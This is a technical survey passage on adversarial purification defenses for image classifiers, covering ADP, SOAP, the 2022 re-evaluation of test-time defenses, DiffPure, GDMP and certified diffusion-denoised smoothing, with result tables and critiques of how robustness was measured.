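Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, made the process much shorter. Their network s learns the score, the gradient of the log-probability, which for an energy-based model equals −∇U(x). They trained it by denoising score matching. The trainer adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x, which gives a noisy image x̃, and adjusts the network to minimize, up to a scaling factor,

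‖x̃ + σ² · s(x̃) − x‖²

Taking a step of size σ² along the score should then remove the noise. Yoon and colleagues expected this training method to suit purification better than the earlier one, which learns the energy and produces the gradient only as a by-product.

Their defense, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 to the input.
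2. Take up to ten steps of the form x ← x + α · s(x), with no further noise.
3. Do this ten times with fresh noise and average the classifier's output probabilities.

The initial noise is about eight times the 8/255 budget, so it masks the perturbation and makes the input look like the noisy images from training. To choose the step size α, the purifier makes a tiny trial move and measures how much the score changes, which indicates how noisy the image still is. It then takes a step that should shrink the score by 5%. Hoang and colleagues point out that such updates can get stuck wherever the estimated score is zero, which may be a saddle point of the density or an error of the network.

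Adding more noise lowered ADP's clean accuracy and raised its robustness, but only up to a point. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, ADP's accuracy was 93.4% on clean inputs and 6.1% under BPDA with EOT. At 0.25 the figures were 86.1% and 70.0%, and at 0.40 they were 77.4% and 69.7%.

| Figures reported by 2021, budget 8/255 | Attack | CIFAR-10: clean / robust | CIFAR-100: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
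| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | PGD | 87.3% / 45.8% | 59.6% / 25.5% |
| Hill and colleagues | BPDA + EOT | 84.1% / 54.9% | 51.7% / 26.1% |
| ADP (Yoon and colleagues) | BPDA + EOT | 86.1% / 69.7% | 60.7% / 39.7% |

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in the same paper scored 64.1%, so ADP appeared to outperform adversarial training, the main rival defense. However, the attacks on the purifiers used approximate gradients, while PGD on an adversarially trained classifier uses exact gradients.

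Some of the paper's results suggest that ADP's reported robustness may be overstated. Without the initial noise, ADP's accuracy was 76.9% under BPDA but only 47.6% under the gradient-free SPSA, which suggests masked gradients. With the noise, BPDA became the stronger attack, with accuracy at 70.0% under BPDA and 80.8% under SPSA. But BPDA could still be strengthened. Accuracy fell as the attacker averaged over more draws, from 76.5% with one to 70.0% with the 15 used for the main result and 67.6% with 50.

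### SOAP

In *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) used a self-supervised task instead of a separate generative model. The correct answer to such a task comes from the data itself, as in predicting how far an image has been rotated. Their system, SOAP, trains the classifier on a self-supervised task alongside its normal one, because an attack is expected to disrupt both. Computing the self-supervised loss doesn't require the true label, so at test time SOAP runs PGD in reverse, adjusting the input to lower that loss.

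The best version for CIFAR-10 required the classifier to give similar outputs for an image and a flipped, cropped copy. It scored about 51% at 8/255, against 42% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. Shi and colleagues also tried an attack that raised the classification loss while keeping the self-supervised loss low. For two of their three tasks, accuracy rose as they gave the self-supervised loss more weight, and they concluded that knowing the defense doesn't help an attacker. That doesn't follow, because an attacker can ignore the self-supervised loss, and the attack they tried didn't take the purification steps into account.

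### Why attackers used approximate gradients

Standard backpropagation through a chain of steps stores the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Backpropagating through the defense of Hill and colleagues takes about 1,500 times the memory of a single step. Nie and colleagues give this as the reason the SOAP and ADP evaluations relied on black-box attacks or approximate gradients. Lee and Kim (2023) write in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the memory problem also led most designers of purification defenses to treat BPDA as the strongest white-box attack.

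Early results from attacks using exact gradients were also discouraging. Du and Mordatch had differentiated through their own Langevin steps, as had Grathwohl and colleagues, but Hill and colleagues found that a plain grey-box attack did as much damage or much more. Hill and colleagues suspected that second derivatives weakened the exact-gradient attacks. These derivatives arise because each Langevin step already contains a gradient of the energy, which the attacker has to differentiate again.

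Memory was a much weaker excuse for ADP, which takes only ten steps.

### The 2022 re-evaluation

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defenses that run an iterative procedure on each input. Seven alter the input and two alter the network's activations. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, except for one defense that corrects activations, which was tested at 2/255.

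| What the defense does for each input | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP: adds noise and follows the score | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| SOAP: lowers a self-supervised loss | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one step to make a detector see a clean image | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Takes many such steps | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
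| Lowers a contrastive loss, comparing altered copies of images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the classifier's first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Corrects activations layer by layer | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Passes features through a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |

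Five of the defenses used a classifier that was already robust. None of the five improved on it, and four made it worse.

Croce and colleagues didn't need BPDA to attack ADP, because every operation in the purifier is differentiable. They backpropagated through the purifier's ten steps and averaged over 200 draws, and ten attack steps lowered robust accuracy to 33.7%. Lee and Kim later measured almost the same drop, from 66.91% under BPDA to 33.48% with direct gradients. ADP still improved robustness far more than most of the other defenses did, since its classifier alone scored zero. But 33.7% is well below what Mądry and colleagues had achieved with adversarial training in 2017.

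Against SOAP, the group still used BPDA but averaged the classifier's gradients over all the intermediate images, not just the final one. This pushes the whole purification path toward a wrong label. They listed the defense of Hill and colleagues but did not test it, so they had no new figure to compare with its 54.9%.

Several of the original evaluations contained the same error. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This happens often on a robust classifier, so researchers who ran AutoAttack on the classifier and passed the results to their defense were largely testing on clean images. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred the highest-loss images, including those that had failed to fool the classifier, the differential-equation defense's score dropped from 60.9% to 52.2%.

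The defense that raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer could not have worked, because raising that confidence doesn't change the answer. It only flattened the loss, which hinders attacks that rely on gradients or confidence scores. An attack that uses only the predicted label reached 66.6% with or without the defense.

Croce and colleagues drew up recommendations for testing such defenses:

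- Transfer attacks from the undefended classifier and from other models, including perturbations that raised the loss without changing the label.
- Check with black-box attacks that the defense is more robust than its classifier alone.
- Attack the full defense with exact gradients where possible. If they fail, use BPDA and try several stand-ins, including gradients from intermediate images.
- For a random defense, use EOT or fix the random seed at each attack step.
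- Design an attack for the particular defense, and expect it to do more damage than a generic one.

They also asked designers to weigh any gain in robustness against the extra computation. They did not reject the approach, and suggested that the extra computation could be an advantage if it increased the attacker's computation by more than the defender's.

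## 2022: DiffPure adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model

In May 2022, three months after Croce and colleagues re-tested the earlier purifiers, Nie and colleagues published DiffPure. It adds a fixed amount of random noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of generator that had recently overtaken GANs in image quality. Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with gradients computed through all of its steps, a test missing from the ADP and SOAP papers. In their tests, DiffPure did better than the best adversarially trained classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but it took more than ten seconds to clean one image.

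### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model is built around a process that gradually turns an image into noise. In the original version this takes 1,000 steps, each of which shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise. Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because many small Gaussian noises add up to one large one. If time t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise), the noised image is

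x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 at every pixel, and α falls from 1 to nearly 0:

α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

The function β sets how fast noise is added. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, increase it linearly from 0.1 to 20, so α falls to about 0.00004 at t = 1. Fu and Wang (2026), in *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory*, show that the step-by-step and continuous versions produce the same distributions at matching times, so t = 0.1 corresponds to step 100 of 1,000.

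Reversing the noising process requires the score, ∇ log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of images noised to level t. Energy-based purifiers use the score of a single distribution, while a diffusion model learns the score at every noise level, using a network that takes t as an extra input.

As with ADP, the trainer adds noise to clean images, but at a random time t, and adjusts the network to minimize

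‖ε_θ(x(t), t) − ε‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. Dividing this prediction by −√(1 − α(t)) gives the score. This works even though nobody knows the true score. A given noisy image could have come from many clean images, each with a different ε, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those possibilities. Fu and Wang prove that this average yields exactly the score of p_t.

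The reverse process then moves from t to t − h in small steps:

x(t − h) ≈ x(t) + β(t)h · [½x(t) + s(x(t), t)] + √(β(t)h) · z

Here s is the learned score and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The term ½x(t) undoes the shrinking, and the score removes noise. The update resembles a Langevin step but gives the score twice as much weight for the same amount of fresh noise. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, split the step into two parts that explain the difference. Half of the score term balances the fresh noise, as in Langevin sampling, and the other half lowers the noise level. To generate a new image, one starts with pure noise at t = 1 and repeats the update until t = 0.

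### DiffPure step by step

A purifier already has an image, so it can start partway. DiffPure takes a possibly attacked input x_a and a noise level t*, and does the following:

1. Draw Gaussian noise ε and compute x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε.
2. Run the reverse process from t* down to 0 in steps of 0.001.
3. Give the result, x̂(0), to the classifier.

At t* = 0.1, the second step runs the network 100 times. Nie and colleagues downloaded public diffusion models, including the CIFAR-10 model of Song and colleagues, instead of training their own, and put them in front of ordinary classifiers. They note that the procedure resembles *SDEdit* (2021), a method for editing images.

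DiffPure is similar to ADP, which also adds noise and follows a learned score. But ADP adds no fresh noise during its steps and does not follow a schedule of noise levels. DiffPure's network receives the expected noise level as an input at each step.

### What the two theorems establish

Nie and colleagues proved two theorems about the choice of t*. The first concerns the KL divergence, a measure of how easily samples from one distribution can be told apart from samples from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising to level t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. Then

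d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

with equality only when p_t = q_t. The proof shows that the divergence falls at a rate of ½β(t) times the average squared difference between the scores of p_t and q_t. That quantity cannot be negative, so adding noise never makes clean and attacked images easier to tell apart. Nie and colleagues conclude that enough noise will "wash out" the perturbation.

The proof applies to any two distributions of images, including cats and trucks, so the noise that hides an adversarial perturbation also hides the class. DiffPure therefore needs enough noise to hide the perturbation, but not so much that the class is lost.

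The second theorem limits how far the purified image can end up from the clean image x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

Here d is the adversarial perturbation and γ is half the integral of β from 0 to t*, so γ grows with t*. The constant C_δ depends on δ and the number of pixel values, and C_s is twice an assumed upper limit on the size of the learned score. The second and third terms grow with t*, which again favors a small noise level.

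Together, the theorems describe a trade-off. A low t* leaves too much of the perturbation in the image, and a high t* lets the purified image drift away from the original. *ADBM* (2024) calls this trade-off inherent in using an ordinary pre-trained diffusion model as a purifier. The theorems do not identify the best value of t* or guarantee that any value gives good protection.

The second one is especially weak. Its bound is smallest at t* = 0, where it equals ‖d‖, the distance before any cleaning, so it never shows that purification brings an image closer to the original. The proof bounds the score's contribution only by its largest possible size and so doesn't account for the network removing noise. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 and 95% probability, the second term alone is about 27.5, which would allow a typical change of a quarter of the full brightness range at every pixel value.

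### The numbers for CIFAR-10

The first theorem is easier to judge with DiffPure's actual settings. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. With β rising from 0.1 to 20, its integral up to that time is

0.1 · 0.1 + ½ · 19.9 · 0.1² = 0.1095

so α = exp(−0.1095) ≈ 0.90. The image is multiplied by √0.90 ≈ 0.95, and the noise has a standard deviation of √0.10 ≈ 0.32 at each pixel value. The model represents pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022). On that scale a budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or 0.063, which shrinks to 0.059 along with the image. At any single pixel, the noise is more than five times as large as the perturbation.

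However, an attacker changes 3,072 values at once. If every value moves by the full budget, the perturbation has a length of 0.059 · √3,072 ≈ 3.3. The noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, so along the perturbation it is still only 0.32. The attacked image therefore lies about ten noise standard deviations from the clean one. Small changes add up inside a classifier through the same effect. The table repeats the calculation for other noise levels.

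| Noise level t* | Image multiplied by | Noise per pixel value | Shift from a full 8/255 perturbation, in noise standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 20 |
| 0.075 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Someone who knew both the clean image and the perturbation could tell from the noised result whether the perturbation was there, with an error rate below one in a million. For this image, the KL divergence falls from infinity at t = 0 to about 52 at t* = 0.1, a decrease, as the theorem requires, but still a large value. Reducing the shift to one standard deviation would take t* = 0.5, where the noise is more than three times the largest value left in the faded image.

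The theorem concerns the distribution of all images, not a single known image. The divergence can be smaller for that distribution because natural images also differ from each other along the perturbation's direction. Still, the calculation shows that noise can cover a perturbation at every pixel without erasing it. The reverse process removes the leftover pattern if the network treats it as noise, so an adaptive attacker will look for a pattern that the network treats as part of the image.

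### Choosing the noise level by experiment

The theorems don't give a value for t*, so Nie and colleagues tried several. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. They used 0.075 for the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 0.1 for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the best value against StAdv was 0.15. (One sentence in the paper swaps the first two values, but its results tables match the values given here.) They used 0.15 for ImageNet, and 0.4 and 0.5 for CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution face photographs, against a larger budget of 16/255.

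These differences qualify the claim that purification needs no assumptions about the attack. The diffusion model is trained without any, but the best t* depends on how the attacker may change the image and how strong the test attack is. Lee and Kim later used a stronger attack and found that DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at around t* = 0.2. A defender who tunes t* against a weak attack may add too little noise.

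Nie and colleagues also tried drawing t* at random for each run. Using values within 0.015 of 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 70.6% to 72.1%, and using values within 0.025 lowered accuracy to 69.2%. Neither change was large compared with the variation between runs.

### The adjoint method

An attack on DiffPure has to differentiate through about 100 runs of a large network. To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recomputes the intermediate images instead of storing them as ordinary backpropagation does.

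The method starts from the purified image x̂(0) and the gradient of the loss with respect to it. It then solves a second differential equation from t = 0 back to t*, using the same random noise as before. As the image retraces its path through the purifier, the method updates the gradient at each step using the derivative of the purification step at that point. At t* this gives the gradient with respect to the noised image, and multiplying by √α(t*) gives the gradient with respect to the attacker's input. Memory use stays the same however many steps the purifier takes.

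In theory the gradient is exact, but a computer takes steps of finite size, so the retraced path can differ from the original. Nie and colleagues checked the method on one-dimensional Gaussian data, where they could work out the true gradient by hand, and found that the error shrank with the step size. They also report that reducing the step from 0.001 to 0.0001 hardly changed DiffPure's robust accuracy.

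The Gaussian test is a useful check on the code, but a Gaussian's score function is linear, while the one a network learns for images is far less regular. The step-size test is more relevant, though a poor gradient can still give a stable result. Lee and Kim later measured much lower robust accuracy by backpropagating directly through a shortened version of the purifier.

### Results against adversarial training

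Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with the leading adversarially trained classifiers on RobustBench, using AutoAttack. Because DiffPure is random, they ran both the standard AutoAttack and a version for randomized defenses, averaged gradients over 20 draws, and reported the lower score. Attacking DiffPure is slow, so they measured robust accuracy on 512 test images. The table compares DiffPure with the most robust classifier of the same architecture trained without extra data.

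| Dataset, budget and classifier | Adversarial training: clean / robust | DiffPure: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 65.2% | 89.0% / 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 91.8% / 78.3% | 91.0% / 78.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, ResNet-50 | 64.0% / 37.9% | 67.8% / 40.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5% / 39.3% | 71.2% / 44.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255, DeiT-S | 66.5% / 35.5% | 73.6% / 43.2% |

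The largest gains in robust accuracy were 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. Under the ℓ2 attack, the two approaches differed by 0.3 points, which is too little to distinguish them with 512 images.

The 7.7-point gain, reported for the transformer DeiT-S, is probably somewhat too high. Nie and colleagues took the adversarially trained model's 35.5% from the paper that introduced it instead of measuring it on their 512 images. Those images seem to have been easier than average, since the four other adversarially trained ImageNet models scored 0.7 to 2.9 points higher on them than on RobustBench. DiffPure would still have come out ahead, but by less.

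The advantage was larger for attacks that the classifier was not trained on. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with methods designed for such attacks, including perceptual adversarial training, which trains on images that differ slightly according to a measure of visual similarity. With t* = 0.125 throughout, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 exceeded that of the best of these methods by 30 points under the ℓ∞ attack, 36 points under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 1, and 5.4 points under StAdv. Its clean accuracy was 88.2%, compared with at most 83.2% for the other methods.

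### Comparisons with other purifiers

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with earlier purifiers using BPDA with EOT, the attack used in earlier work. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 81.4% and ADP's was 70.0%. AutoAttack with adjoint gradients had reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 70.6%, so the BPDA result overstated its robustness by more than ten points.

On CelebA-HQ, the classifier had to decide whether a person was wearing eyeglasses. Under BPDA with EOT, DiffPure scored 90.6%, compared with 75.0% for the best GAN-based purifier and 0% for one based on a variational autoencoder. When the classifier had to detect smiling instead, DiffPure scored 59.1%, compared with 40.4% for the best GAN-based purifier and 50% for random guessing.

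Nie and colleagues also tested different ways of running the same CIFAR-10 diffusion model. All three versions in the table faced AutoAttack at 8/255.

| How the purifier removes the perturbation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin sampling with the score for clean images | 87.4% | 38.5% |
| Noising, then a reverse process without fresh noise | 90.8% | 39.9% |
| Noising, then the usual random reverse process (DiffPure) | 89.0% | 70.6% |

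The first result suggests that a score learned for clean images is unreliable on attacked ones. The second is more surprising, because the version without fresh noise starts from an equally noisy image and keeps slightly more clean accuracy. Nie and colleagues attribute its weakness to reduced randomness. Zhang and colleagues point out that if neither the noising nor the denoising is random, the purifier exactly undoes its own changes and returns the attacked image. Some randomness is therefore necessary, but fresh noise may produce the 30-point gap either by helping to remove the perturbation or merely by making useful gradients harder to find.

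### Checks for masked gradients

Following the recommendations of Croce and colleagues, Nie and colleagues also ran attacks that do not use the purifier's gradients. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 89.6% accuracy on images that AutoAttack had generated against the undefended classifier, and 85.4% under Square Attack. Both figures are well above the 70.6% under the adaptive white-box attack, as expected when such an attack is working.

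In another test, the attacker ignored the classifier and tried only to make the purified image as different as possible from the input. This left accuracy at 85.0%, compared with 75.9% when the same method attacked the purifier and classifier together.

Nie and colleagues claimed too much when they took the Square Attack result as direct evidence that DiffPure does not depend on masked gradients. The test shows that their gradients were more useful than none, but not that they were accurate. In a few cases, the standard version of AutoAttack also did more damage than the version meant for random defenses, which suggested that the attacks could be improved.

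### Running time

On a V100 graphics card, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it at t* = 0.1, which is 190 times as long. For ImageNet at t* = 0.15, the time rose from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds. The time grows in proportion to t*, so adding more noise slows classification as well as lowering clean accuracy.

Much of this computation turned out to be avoidable. In a CIFAR-10 test by Zhang and colleagues, using 25 denoising steps instead of 100 lowered a diffusion purifier's robust accuracy only from 89.3% to 88.0%, although images generated from scratch with so few steps became much worse. They suggest that purification tolerates large steps because it starts from a slightly noisy image rather than pure noise. Using fewer steps also reduces the computation needed to attack the purifier, since the attacker has fewer steps to differentiate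 through.

### GDMP: guiding the result toward the input

In the same month, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) published a similar purifier, GDMP, in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*. They tried to ease the trade-off in t* in two ways.

The first is to clean the image several times, with less noise per round than DiffPure uses, so that later rounds can remove what earlier ones missed. One CIFAR-10 test used four rounds of 36 steps, out of the diffusion model's 1,000. The noise in each round has a standard deviation of a little over 0.1 per pixel value, about a third of DiffPure's. Several light rounds worked better than one heavy round, but too many rounds lowered accuracy again because the image drifted a little each time.

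The second change, guidance, is meant to limit that drift. Ideally the purifier would keep the image close to the clean original, but it has only the attacked version. Wang and colleagues use that instead, since the two differ by at most the perturbation budget. At each reverse step they noise the attacked image to the current level t, which gives x_adv(t), and shift the average of the next image by

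−s_t · Σ · ∇D(x(t), x_adv(t))

D measures how different the two images are, either by mean squared error or by a measure of structural similarity called SSIM. Σ is the variance of the step, and s_t is the strength of the guidance. If s_t is too large, the purifier copies the perturbation back into the image. Wang and colleagues therefore make it proportional to the size of the noise divided by the size of the perturbation:

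s_t = a · 3√(1 − α(t)) / (ε · √α(t))

In this formula, ε is the perturbation budget and a is a hand-tuned constant. The guidance is strong early, when noise covers the perturbation in x_adv(t), and weakens as the noise decreases. Setting the guidance strength this way requires guessing the attacker's budget, which DiffPure doesn't use explicitly.

Guidance made little difference in the main CIFAR-10 test. Against PGD aimed at the classifier alone, GDMP scored 88.7% without guidance and 90.1% with it, and its clean accuracy was 93.5% in both cases. Its best ImageNet result at 4/255, 70.9%, was also measured against an attack that did not target the purifier.

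Wang and colleagues ran GDMP for two rounds of 50 steps in an adaptive test on CIFAR-10. It scored 79.6% under BPDA with EOT and 87.4% under the gradient-free SPSA. They did not compute gradients through the purifier, so their evaluation was weaker than DiffPure's. It also could not properly test the main risk of guidance, which is that the attacker's image directly influences every denoising step. Lee and Kim later attacked GDMP with gradients computed through the purifier and found it more robust without guidance.

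## 2022 to 2026: purifiers with a mathematical guarantee

DiffPure's scores, like those of earlier purifiers, are upper bounds that a stronger attack can lower. In June 2022, a month after DiffPure appeared, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues) presented a diffusion purifier with a lower bound on its accuracy under attack. For 71% of the ImageNet photographs tested, the paper certified that no change with an ℓ2 length below 0.5 would make the system wrong. The guarantee comes from randomized smoothing, which requires the system to classify thousands of noisy copies of each image.

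### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. Its answer is the label that f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far an attacker can move x without changing this answer. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance R of x, where

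R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 in 90% of cases. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.5 · 1.28 = 0.64, which is more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

The proof is short when there are only two classes. Changing the image by d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The defender knows only that f gives the top label to a share p_A of the original cloud. In the worst case, f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to d, so that the cloud moves straight toward the wrong side. The share that still gets the top label is then

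Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖d‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖d‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. The argument holds for every f, including random ones, so f can be a purifier followed by a classifier. The argument also holds whether or not the attacker knows the weights.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from N noisy copies and uses a lower bound, usually one with at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius above r.

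### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Smoothing works well only if f can classify very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained f on such images and certified 49% of ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Carlini and colleagues instead put a public diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier. For each noisy copy, their system does the following:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
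2. Find the time t at which the diffusion model expects this much noise, and multiply the noisy image by √α(t).
3. Run the diffusion network once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

The second step is necessary because smoothing, unlike diffusion, does not shrink the image. Dividing a diffused image by √α(t) restores its brightness and leaves noise with variance (1 − α(t))/α(t), so the right time is the one at which

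σ² = (1 − α(t)) / α(t)

The diffusion model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1, which gives α = 0.5. DiffPure's noise schedule reaches this α at about t = 0.26, well above the t = 0.1 that DiffPure used against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

Diffusion models normally remove noise over many steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate after only one. The first estimate uses all the information about the original that the noisy image contains. Each further step of the usual process adds fresh noise, which destroys some of that information, and the network replaces it with detail that wasn't in the original. One step leaves the image blurry but mostly faithful, and the extra steps sharpen it but sometimes change the object it shows.

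The harm comes from the fresh noise, not the number of steps. A sampler that runs the network 35 times without adding fresh noise beat the single step, raising a wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5.

This result may help explain why DiffPure was so much less robust without fresh noise. A certificate doesn't depend on gradients, and here fresh noise in a single run lowers accuracy. This supports the suspicion that fresh noise seemed to help DiffPure partly because it hindered the attack, but the two systems differ too much to be sure.

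On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. The advantage disappeared at large radii; at 3.0, they certified 13.1%, while the best specially trained classifier reached 23.4%. On CIFAR-10, they certified 63.0% at a radius of 0.5. Clean accuracy there was 88.1%, down from 97.9% for the classifier alone.

They also tested why a diffusion model does better than a denoiser trained for one noise level. At σ = 0.5, a classifier correctly labeled 60.1% of images cleaned by a network trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% of images cleaned by a network trained on the full range of noise levels.

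### DensePure: voting on each noisy copy

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) kept the random reverse process but ran it 40 times on every noisy copy, with ten steps per run. The classifier labels all 40 results, and the most common label becomes that copy's vote. The smoothing theorem still applies because it allows f to be random.

They based the design on a property of the ideal reverse process. Starting from an attacked image x_a, it produces a clean image x with a probability density proportional to

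p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / 2σ²)

where p is the density of natural images. Likely results are therefore both natural-looking and close to the input, and a vote over many runs should find the class with the most probability. A real network only approximates this process, but the certified figures don't rely on the approximation being good.

DensePure raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 77.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 42.2% at 2.0, using the same models as Carlini and colleagues. Taking more steps lowered certified accuracy without the vote, as the fresh-noise explanation predicts, but raised it with the vote. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that moving from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

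Certification takes a great deal of computation. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that certifying one ImageNet image with DensePure took up to 52 minutes, using 10,000 noisy copies.

### The diffusion model as the classifier

In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) replaced the separate classifier with a diffusion model that takes a class label as an extra input. The system adds noise to the image at many levels, and the model restores each noisy version once for each class. The system then picks the class with the smallest weighted restoration error.

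Chen and colleagues first proved a limit on how fast this classifier's output can change as the image changes. This limit gives a certificate without random smoothing, but the certificate is weak because it assumes the output changes at the maximum rate along the attacker's entire path. The certified radius can never exceed 0.39, and it averaged 0.156 in their tests.

They then adapted the method to classify noisy images, so they could apply the smoothing theorem. On CIFAR-10 this certified 82.2% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5, without training on any other dataset. Applying ordinary diffusion denoising and then the original diffusion classifier certified only 68.8% at 0.25.

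With ten classes, 1,000 noise levels and 10,000 noisy copies, the best version needs about 100 million network runs per image, though the paper's own total is ten times as high. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels and discarded unlikely classes early.

### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the mismatch between denoised images and the clean images used to train classifiers. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that denoising multiplies any error in the network's noise estimate by the noise level σ, so the mismatch tends to grow with the noise. They searched for noise that made the denoised images as confusing as possible to the classifier, then trained it on those images.

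Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) were more selective in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, excluding denoised images that no longer seemed to show the right class, because training on these teaches the classifier wrong associations. They updated only 1% of the classifier's weights and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4%. Both methods lose one advantage of purification, that the classifier needs no retraining.

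| Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10: 0.5 | CIFAR-10: 1.0 | ImageNet: 0.5 | ImageNet: 1.0 | ImageNet: 2.0 | ImageNet: 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 43.0% | 22.0% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| DensePure, 2022 | 64.6% | 37.4% | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 70.7% | 38.2% | not tested at full size | not tested at full size | not tested at full size | not tested at full size |
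| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 62.8% | 46.6% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their ImageNet results as the best so far, but they didn't compare them with DensePure's. They also tested only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of four or five points, so the two methods are too close to rank on ImageNet. Lei and colleagues' faster method may be the more practical advance. They trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. It beat Carlini and colleagues' method on ImageNet by 5.3 points on average, with one eighty-fifth of the computation.

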